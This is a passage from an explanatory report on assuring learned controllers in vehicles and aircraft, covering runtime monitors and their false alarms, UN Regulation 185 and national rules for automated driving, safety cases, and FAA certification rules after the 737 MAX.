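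As the detector, the researchers trained a second network on the same images to compress and then rebuild each one. Such a network rebuilds unfamiliar images much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggered the brakes.

To choose the threshold, the researchers made 100 runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position. They recorded the detector's score whenever the first network's estimate became wrong by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres. A designer willing to miss 5% of these errors sets the threshold so that about 5% of the recorded scores fall below it. In 900 further runs, the share of missed errors stayed within the chosen tolerance, and at a tolerance of 5% there were almost no false alarms. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the stops prevented it from doing so. The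 other stops were unnecessary, mostly because not every error in the estimate leads to an accident.

The method's guarantee weakens if conditions in service differ from those in the recorded runs. The method also needs at least 20 recorded failures to guarantee that it misses no more than 5% of errors, and at least 1,000 to guarantee no more than 0.1%. With fewer, it can meet the guarantee only by sounding the alarm all the time.

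A familiar image can also cause a failure. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that on a clear morning a similar taxiing network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. They therefore trained their detector to recognise images that lead to failures, using 240,000 simulated images from three airports, and tested it on evening images from those airports and two others.

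| Test | Dangerous images caught | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold, all five airports | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Stricter threshold, all five airports | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Stricter threshold, San Francisco only | 99.9% | 70–72% |

On images from San Francisco, which was not in the training data, the detector flagged almost every dangerous image but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. An aircraft that braked at every alarm would therefore make little progress.

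### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors in a car with a remote control centre. One monitor compares the objects found by separate perception systems, but only within a zone around the car that grows with the car's speed. The other looks for objects or behaviour that were not in the training data. Either can trigger an emergency stop, and an operator at the control centre handles problems the car cannot resolve.

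The researchers tried each monitor in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. To test the first, they put a picture of a car on a box in the road. The camera system identified a truck, the laser system did not identify any vehicle, and the ID.3 stopped. With only two systems, the monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which is right, and it would not react if both made the same mistake.

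In the test of the second monitor, a person lay in the road. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception system on the recording, the system recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer triggered a stop. This is an improvement only if the car's ordinary driving software brakes for the pedestrian, which the paper does not report.

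Aslam and colleagues describe these tests as a qualitative first evaluation. They report no detection rates, false alarm rates or reaction times, and have not yet validated the switch to the simpler backup perception system. The tests show that the monitors can work in two staged situations, but not how reliable they would be in traffic.

### When the monitor fails with the controller

A controller that fails once in 100,000 hours, with a monitor that misses 1% of failures, has one undetected failure in 10 million hours. This assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss a failure that comes from a cause it shares with the controller. If a share b of controller failures also blinds the monitor, and it misses a share m of the rest, then:

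undetected failures per hour = controller failures per hour × [b + (1 − b) × m]

If b is 10%, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 instead of 0.01, so undetected failures are about eleven times as frequent.

| Failures that also blind the monitor | Other failures missed | Hours per undetected failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 million |
| 10% | 1% | 0.92 million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.99 million |
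| 1% | 1% | 5.0 million |

Reducing the shared failures to a tenth helps much more than making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures, which barely helps. For a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day, the first row corresponds to one undetected failure about every 11 months, and the second to one a month.

The overheated Airbus computers are an example of how such a shared cause can arise. The detectors in both taxiing simulations also used the same camera as the controller they were checking. The Collins monitors mostly avoided sharing sensors with the controller.

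Measuring b, the share of controller failures that also blind the monitor, is difficult. At one controller failure per 100,000 hours, a fleet would have to drive about 10 million hours to collect 100 failures, and only around ten of these would blind the monitor. Engineers can create failures deliberately, but the result depends on which failures they think of.

### Objections and replies

A monitor can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that caught 29 of 31 silent failures in a pedestrian detector, with no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. In the two failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The paper attributes these misses to a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, but the danger to the pedestrian is the same. Because the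 sample is small, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%, and the false alarm rate in normal scenarios could be as high as 3.6%.

A monitor can instead use limits that do not depend on labels, such as a minimum distance to any solid object. This works well for taxiing, where the monitor mainly needs the aircraft's distance from the centreline. In a city, however, a monitor has to detect a pedestrian before it can measure the distance, and it may need perception software nearly as complex as the controller's. Cofer also questions whether engineers can make the monitor and fallback easier to verify than the learned component.

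False alarms are a second problem. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated the false alarm rate above which a monitor for simulated robots would do more harm than good. In one test, the monitor caught 88% of failures but gave false alarms in 7.25% of successful attempts, well above the break-even rate of about 1%. The break-even rate for road vehicles could be higher, because a collision does far more harm than a robot's failed task, or lower, because serious failures are much rarer on the road. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), also on robots, found that the false alarm rate rose from 8–9% to 19–37% when several conditions changed together.

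Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by slowing the vehicle before stopping it, as Collins did. They can also make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more failures. Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles was a compromise of this kind.

Detecting a problem also does little good unless the vehicle can respond safely. In one set of simulations, *Dual Stress* (2026) found that full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of 85 collisions. The researchers had not yet tested braking at other times, so some of the benefit may have come from braking itself rather than the alarm's timing. Braking helps less when traffic is close behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 simulated drives that failed despite a monitor. Only nine involved a late or missed detection, and the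 main problem was that the fallback could not recover in dense traffic or on difficult routes.

The best response is to avoid situations with no safe fallback. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, a simulated drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land. It slowed down, and began to cross only when it had a plan for reaching safe ground on the far side if its vision failed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to fallbacks that engineers cannot prove safe in advance. The system checks each fallback plan while running and keeps the last one that passed in case the next one fails. Both approaches make the vehicle more cautious and rely on an accurate model of how it and its surroundings will behave.

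### What is left for the operator

ASTM F3269 allows a human to act as the fallback, provided they are ready the moment the monitor selects them and can keep the aircraft within its limits. A pilot in cruise might manage this, but a driver with about a second to respond, as in the simulator study of silent failures, could not do so reliably. In the standard's example of ground collision avoidance, even a licensed pilot is classed as "unassured", because pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

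Operators are better suited to decisions that can wait a little. At the Dependability Cage's control centre, an operator can change the car's driving mode, drive it remotely or send someone to help, and must confirm that the problem is over before the car resumes control. In *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse (2026) similarly aims for future cockpits to give crews the time and data to assess a situation and decide well.

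Pilots also have to take over some of the work when automatic protection is lost. An Airbus normally prevents its pilots from exceeding safe flight limits. If two of its three air data and inertial units are unavailable, it can only warn them, and they have to stay within the limits themselves. The computers alert the crew to this change, but a monitor can also fail without any alert, and the operator may go on relying on it.

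Airbus keeps its standby computers powered so that hidden faults show up before the computers have to take over. A car could similarly test its monitor before each trip by playing it a recorded failure and checking that it raises the alarm. Passing this test would be better evidence that the monitor works than a green light would be, but it would not show that the monitor can catch other failures.

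## What the rules for automated vehicles require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Both require the manufacturer to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it, which relieves the operator of much of the checking.

### Two instruments and their start dates

The forum works under two treaties, so it wrote two versions of the rules. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement among countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN Regulation covers cars, buses and trucks. It is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on a website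 that catalogues vehicle regulations.

Neither instrument has yet changed what a manufacturer may sell. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month. After the Regulation takes effect, countries write it into their own rules. The EU does this by publishing the text in its Official Journal, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains.

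The GTR takes effect in a country only when that country puts it into national law. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" do so, though the text may still influence what American regulators consider good evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the drafters that her country was basing its national regulation on the GTR draft and adding more detailed provisions.

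Authorities will also need guidance, because much of the wording is general. In May, for example, the drafters discussed whether "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, but they postponed the question. The forum may adopt its official guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). An authority could therefore receive its first application before countries have agreed on how to interpret the rules.

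### What the manufacturer has to show

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules don't quantify this standard. Sidley reports that the draft GTR required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it respond to whatever matters for driving, but set no measurable thresholds. Because these duties concern what is safe in the situation, an ADS could breach them by hitting a stationary car even while following its designer's specification, as the Ford in San Antonio may have done. The rules would not cover the Ford itself, because it has driver assistance rather than an ADS.

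Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely less on pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service.

The safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from the first design to the last vehicle on the road. It covers, for example, who may approve a software update and how a test driver's report reaches the engineers. Sidley notes that the draft GTR called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The Tempe crash shows why regulators care about these procedures. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of safety drivers contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death, as did the driver's inattention.

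Manufacturers must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads. A simulator can run thousands of versions of a scene, such as a child stepping out at slightly different moments. Track tests use a real vehicle, with a dummy in place of the child. Road tests expose the ADS to situations that nobody thought to stage. Simulation is the easiest test to get wrong, since a simulation that omits camera glare will make a controller look better than it is. Manufacturers must therefore show that their simulations are credible, and a late proposal to amend the GTR would require them to document the limits of each simulation tool.

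The manufacturer must monitor the vehicles after they go on sale, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data, the kind investigators lacked after the San Antonio crash.

### Why test miles cannot settle the question

A simpler rule would require an ADS to drive until its record proved that it was safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how long this would take in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If an ADS caused deaths at a rate r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

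n = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

One death during the test raises the requirement, and measuring the rate, instead of only putting a ceiling on it, raises it much further.

| What the tester wants to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer injuries than human drivers (77 per 100 million miles), with none in the test | 3.9 million |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers, with none in the test | 275 million |
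| Fewer deaths than human drivers, with one in the test | 435 million |
| The death rate to within about 20% | 8.8 billion |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have since grown. If 3,000 robotaxis each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover that distance in about 20 months.

By then, however, the company would have updated its software many times. The early miles count as evidence about the latest version only if somebody can argue that the changes did not affect safety. Miles on city streets in Arizona are also weak evidence of safety on a snowy motorway. And the figure of 1.09 includes deaths caused by drunk and speeding drivers, whereas the UN rules compare an ADS with a careful driver. If careful drivers caused deaths at half the average rate, the test would take 550 million miles.

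Injury rates can be measured much sooner than death rates, and a fleet that injures fewer people probably kills fewer too. But this is not certain, because an ADS could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills at high speed.

### A claim, its argument and its evidence

A safety case combines test results with reasons to think they apply to the vehicle on the road. It breaks the main claim, that the ADS is acceptably safe, into smaller claims that someone can check. A claim about the blocked radar from the display examples above could look like the one below, which uses invented figures.

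| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Slush on the front radar does not create an unreasonable risk of a collision |
| Argument | The ADS detects the blockage by comparing the radar with the cameras, then slows until the cameras alone can see far enough ahead for it to stop. Blockages that it misses are rare enough to accept |
| Evidence | 300 track tests with slush on the radar, in which the ADS detected every blockage; braking tests at the lower speed; service records showing one blockage per 10,000 hours |

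Detecting slush in all 300 tests shows with 95% confidence only that the ADS misses no more than 1% of blockages, because a system that missed 1% would still pass every test about 5% of the time. If a blockage occurs once per 10,000 hours, a 1% miss rate means one undetected blockage per million hours, or about one every 33 days in a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day. The manufacturer would need another argument to show that few of these missed blockages would end in a crash.

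A good reviewer would also ask where the testers put the slush, because slush that reaches the radar may well reach the cameras too. The comparison would then fail just when the ADS depends on it. Tests with clean cameras would not answer that objection, however many the testers ran.

Some safety cases include claims about people. At Machynlleth, the supplier relied on a check that the signallers' screen could not support. A safety case that relies on an operator to catch a fault should show that the operator can see the fault and has time to act.

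### What the standards add

Manufacturers draw on industry standards to decide which claims they need. Following a standard doesn't by itself make a vehicle legal or safe, but an assessor can check the work against it.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers | Question about the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | What happens if the radar's cable breaks? |
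| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Could slush look like an empty road? |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | The contents of a safety case for an autonomous vehicle | Did anyone consider slush on the cameras too? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components and the data behind them | Did the training images include winter roads? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and testing of a complete ADS | Is it safe to slow down in this traffic? |

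ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. Hazards with higher combined ratings need stricter design and testing. For the last rating, controllability, engineers judge what share of drivers could avoid the harm. Roughly, a hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% could and "normally controllable" if at least 90% could. Below 90%, engineers must treat it as difficult or impossible to control.

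The driving experiments suggest that silent failures often belong in that last class, since well over 10% of responses failed both in the Guangzhou simulator and on Victor and colleagues' test track. Most of these silent failures involved hazards that the automation was unable to handle, so ISO 26262 would not strictly apply. Still, an engineer would need better evidence than these experiments to rate such a failure as normally controllable.

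ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous because the specification is incomplete or the sensors are not good enough. Ford's 65 mph rule is one such limitation. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at the navigation screen for several seconds. It divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Engineers try to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level, and they search for unknown hazards until few are likely to remain. They can never be sure how many remain, which was also a weakness of the display models.

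UL 4600 comes from UL, an American safety organisation, and Philip Koopman was its principal author. It lists matters that a safety case must address or justify leaving out, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also calls for independent assessment and for companies to choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption. In the slush example, the company would keep counting blockages. If they occurred once per 1,000 hours instead of the assumed once per 10,000, the argument would have failed, even if no car had crashed.

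The two newest documents are less settled than full ISO standards. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, where a gap in the training data can cause an error even when the code is correct. ISO/TS 5083 combines the various methods for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

Regulators have not settled how far learned controllers need their own rules. Japan collected the views of governments and industry on end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the participants agreed that UN Regulation 185 generally works for these systems and that they should not be a special case. The participants also wanted controllers to be explainable, so that engineers can trace a failure to its cause. The controller's own written reasons would be a poor basis for this because they often do not match its planned path.

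### What an ADS has to tell its user

UN Regulation 185 distinguishes two kinds of automated driving feature. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that one kind can rely on a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, while the other cannot, even if someone is in the driver's seat. Both kinds must aim for a safe stopping place when they leave the conditions they were built for. The UN calls the end state a mitigated risk condition, roughly equivalent to the minimal risk condition above.

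A person who tries to switch a feature on must get immediate feedback on whether it worked, according to Sidley. An ADS can be ready to drive without driving, and a diagram in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to align "operating mode" diagram with ADS regulations* distinguishes an available feature from an active one. Someone who confuses the two may look away from the road while no system is driving. A handover to someone who isn't ready could also leave nobody driving, so the ADS must first check that the fallback user is ready, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's account of the rules.

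Users can tell from all this who is driving, but not whether the ADS has detected the stopped car ahead. A user who is allowed to look away probably doesn't need to know that.

That defence does not extend to driver assistance, which has its own UN Regulation, number 171. In the text published on EUR-Lex, driver assistance never replaces the driver, who stays responsible for the vehicle throughout. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the same forum adopted changes to Regulation 171 in June. The European Commission describes the proposal as covering manoeuvres that the system starts by itself on highways, without prompting the driver to keep hold of the wheel. A driver who didn't start a lane change has to work out what the car is doing before judging whether it is safe, often with little time.

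### The human's legal role

National and UN rules give the human very different jobs.

| Rules | Person | Must watch all the time? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver | Yes | Supervise and correct the car |
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver as fallback | No | Take over on request |
| Germany, 2021 law | Technical supervisor | No | Approve manoeuvres or switch the system off |
| UK, 2024 Act | User-in-charge | No | Take over on request |
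| UK, 2024 Act | Licensed operator | No | Detect and deal with problems during the journey |
| California, 2018 testing rules | Remote operator | Monitors the vehicle | Communicate with passengers; may also drive or stop the vehicle |

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, was the first to let drivers of ordinary cars stop watching the road. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and a later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The system must have detected at least two signs in the previous 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

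The 10 seconds allowed for a takeover is consistent with the research on comfortable takeovers that Bloomfield and colleagues cite. The signs of availability are weaker evidence that the driver is ready, because a driver who is blinking and moving is awake but may not know what is on the road. The Regulation allows this because the car is expected to keep driving safely during the handover. However, if the car misreads the road and does not request a takeover, the 10-second period does not begin.

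Germany's 2021 law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, as long as a technical supervisor is available. When the vehicle can't continue under its normal rules, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or switch the system off, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, for example in automotive or electrical engineering. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, by contrast, need a local driving licence.

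German law also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. This makes rejecting bad advice, which the companies say their vehicles do, a legal duty, but it would give little protection in a case like the Austin incident.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A company therefore can't call a vehicle self-driving if it relies on a person to watch for situations the vehicle can't handle. While the system drives, the user-in-charge is immune from most offences concerning the manner of driving, and a government-authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle behaves. Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator. In 2025, the government said it planned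 to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

This is the clearest of the approaches because it establishes in advance that passengers are not expected to keep the vehicle safe. Its weakness is that the operator must detect problems during journeys that nobody has to watch. The operator may not learn of a problem unless the vehicle, a passenger or a bystander reports it.

According to Sidley's analysis in early 2026, the United States had no federal regulation specifically for the safety of automated driving systems. Federal safety standards apply to the vehicle, and the manufacturer certifies that it meets them. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but its standards don't regulate the qualifications, workload or response time of remote staff. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand the agency's powers and replace much of the current mix of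 state rules.

California's 2018 rules for testing vehicles without a driver went further, requiring a remote operator with the right class of driving licence, and a communication link that the company monitored continuously. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. A state law signed in 2024 addresses problems like those San Francisco had during its power cut. From July 2026, it requires companies to give emergency officials a way to speak to a remote human, and to direct their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an official's message.

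Such rules make remote staff easier to reach, but do less to show whether those staff can judge a scene correctly from the vehicle's cameras. Regulators could test this by sending staff recorded scenes with known answers and counting the errors.

### Who checks the manufacturer

The company that wants to sell the vehicle also writes the safety case, chooses most of the tests and employs the people who know the system's weaknesses. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that even honest writers of a safety case risk confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She recommends that engineers try to show that it is unsafe instead.

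The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left many of the hazards open or unclassified. An independent adviser did not catch these problems. A second review therefore adds little if the reviewer trusts the original assessment.

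Outside review under the UN rules is meant to address this objection. Under the UN Regulation, an approval authority reviews the safety case and can run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. Under the GTR, a country may give the review to another assessor. Auditors examine the management system. The reports should show if the ADS behaves worse in service than predicted in the safety case.

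This is a reasonable answer if the reviewers have the skill and time to disagree. A manufacturer may have hundreds of engineers who know the system, while an authority may have a handful seeing it for the first time. Countries that accept each other's approvals also depend on the weakest authority among them. Confirmatory tests help most when the authority picks scenarios the manufacturer has not prepared for.

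Reports on vehicles in service have a similar weakness, since the company collects the data. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the company's first reports to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. The authorities could enforce the duty to report only because they also had video of the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

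Companies can also follow the rules and still leave out useful information if the rules define an event narrowly. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the UN reporting list from April, points out that manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. If a vehicle reaches this condition in an unsafe place, they don't have to report it under the same heading, because the Regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. A robotaxi that stopped across the exit of a fire station, with its parking brake on, could count as having successfully reached a mitigated risk condition.

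## What the rules for aircraft and ships require

The UN rules for automated driving are meant to keep vehicles safe even if nobody on board notices a fault. The rules for large aeroplanes let a manufacturer rely on pilots to deal with certain failures if it shows that the pilots will recognise those failures and have time to respond.

### What pilots must be able to see

Part 25 of the US aviation regulations sets the design standards for large aeroplanes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching standards, and the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) aligns the US guidance on cockpit equipment with EASA's. Four of the rules most directly concern whether pilots can check the automation.

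| Rule | What displays and alerts must do | What it assumes about the crew |
|---|---|---|
| § 25.1302, equipment the crew use | Give the information each task needs, clearly and unambiguously | They are qualified, know the equipment and make ordinary mistakes |
| § 25.1309, system failures | Report unsafe conditions in time for the crew to correct them | They will respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and are not overloaded |
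| § 25.1322, alerts | Rank alerts by urgency and present urgent ones through at least two senses | A noticeable enough alert will get their attention |
| § 25.1329, autopilot and autothrust | Show active modes, armed modes and changes of mode | They will start to correct a malfunction within a reasonable time |

Section 25.1302 also requires equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires designs that help pilots manage their own errors, except for reckless or malicious ones and slips in manual flying. The US Department of Transportation adopted it to reduce crew errors caused by poor design. It therefore covers pilot errors, such as selecting the wrong mode, more thoroughly than incorrect behavior by the controller after the pilot has selected the correct mode.

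The autopilot rule, § 25.1329, distinguishes between a command and a mode by not accepting the position of a switch as an indication of the mode. Even a correct label achieves little if the crew do not act on it, as with the RETARD label on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which would satisfy this part of the rule.

The alerting rule defines three levels of alert (FAA, 2022). A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through two of three senses (sight, hearing and touch). A steering-wheel icon that silently turns from green to grey when a car loses the lane markings would fail this requirement.

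Since September 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has also required designers to provide an alert to the crew whenever the flight controls enter a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles. The requirement applies to new designs, so airlines do not have to modify the aircraft they already fly.

### How often a failure may happen

The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's guidance on § 25.1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure's severity partly by its effect on the crew.

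| Severity | Effect on the crew or aircraft | Highest acceptable frequency, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | Once per 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly more work, or less efficient crew performance | Once per 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Too much work or distress for the crew to perform reliably | Once per 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once per billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

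The billion-hour figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They wanted Concorde to do better than that. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate.

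Silent failures are known as latent failures. Designers must eliminate the dangerous ones where practical and otherwise limit how long they can go unnoticed. One acceptable way is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. If a monitor fails silently once per 100,000 hours, something has to test it at least every 100 hours. If the controller it monitors fails dangerously once per million hours, the chance of both failures together is then about one per billion hours, provided that they have no common cause.

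The FAA regards periodic crew checks as a poor substitute for automatic detection where the latter is practical. On the Cambrian lines, the supplier instead relied on signallers to check restrictions, and so left the restrictions in erasable memory.

Alerts can also fail, so if a fault would be catastrophic without a warning, the manufacturer has to show that the fault and the loss of its warning will almost never occur together. This standard is much stricter than the one a status light in a car has to meet.

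### Counting on the pilots

Before a manufacturer can rely on a pilot's response, the FAA expects it to verify that:

1. the system really provides the indication, with sensors and logic that detect the problem in all the relevant conditions;
2. the crew will recognise it;
3. they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time.

This would have exposed the weakness in the motorway assistant's amber lamp, which depended on software that could misclassify slush as an empty road. If the manufacturer cannot verify all three, it must change the system or the task.

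If it can, however, the safety analysis may treat the response as certain. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a number on crew error, and simulators indeed cannot measure how often crews miss very rare faults. But leaving out the number has the same effect as setting it to zero. Suppose a fault occurs once per million hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilots respond. If crews failed to respond one time in ten, the fault would cause a crash once per 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the target allows.

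A manufacturer could guard against this by testing whether the design would still be acceptable under a pessimistic guess, such as the crew missing one response in ten. The FAA asks manufacturers for a similar but weaker check, which is to consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all. It also tells them not to substitute crew action for good design.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

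Before the two 737 MAX accidents, Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the nose-down movement, pull back and correct the trim, all within a few seconds. Because the rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure, the rating also made it easier to accept a function that relied on one sensor.

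In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving only the trim. The engineers had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the pilots in the accidents did. A US House committee found in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in an earlier simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic.

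The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could set off when they predict how pilots will respond. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to change its certification process. To carry out one part of this law, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 emphasising that manufacturers must document failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA also asks them to consider how complicated the response is, what training the crew have had, and how the number of simultaneous failures might affect the crew.

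These changes address what went wrong in the MAX assessment, but the guidance is voluntary and manufacturers still justify their own figures for response time. A company that believes in its design may again choose pilots, scenarios and alerts that support the figure it needs.

Congress also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems separated warnings, cautions and advisories. It later exempted the two remaining versions of the 737 MAX, provided Boeing added another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The exemption spared pilots who switch between versions of the 737 from having to use two different alerting systems, but it kept an older design in production.

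### Assurance by process

Failure rates make sense for parts that wear out or break, but software does neither and makes the same mistake every time the same conditions arise. The FAA notes that engineers once found such mistakes by testing every state of a system, but that modern systems have too many states for this. Regulators therefore also accept evidence about how carefully the manufacturer developed the system.

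Three industry standards describe the usual process. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, in which engineers list what could go wrong and how bad it would be. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including checks that the requirements are correct and complete. DO-178C covers software and sets stricter requirements where an error could do more harm.

Take a simple altitude alert. The process runs roughly like this:

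1. The safety assessment finds that a crew who miss their selected altitude could come too close to another aircraft.
2. A system requirement calls for a tone before the aircraft reaches that altitude.
3. A software requirement makes this exact, so that the tone sounds when the difference falls to 300 feet.
4. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the difference with 300.
5. Testers try 301, 300 and 299 feet, and record which requirement each test covers.
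6. They check that the tests have exercised all of the code.

Engineers can follow the links in both directions to find functions that are missing from the code and code that no requirement calls for, which may do something nobody wanted. The last step helps find this extra code, because tests written from the requirements will probably never reach it. For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

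This chain is good evidence that software does what its designer specified, but weak evidence that the specification is safe. For example, the MCAS software followed its requirements when it acted on a false reading from one sensor.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

If a trained network has to find the runway in a camera image, engineers can still complete the first steps. They can work out what happens if the network puts the runway in the wrong place, and write a requirement for its accuracy in stated conditions.

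With a neural network, the chain of requirements breaks at the software requirement. Engineers use a network because nobody can write a rule for every arrangement of pixels that makes up a runway. They train it on thousands of labelled images instead. Each image shows the right answer for one case, but the images don't specify what to do in the cases between them. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may be unable to describe the behaviour of such systems fully by breaking down requirements.

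The link between the requirements and the code then loses most of its value, because training turns the images into perhaps millions of numerical weights. A reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but cannot tell which of them meet a given requirement or which serve none.

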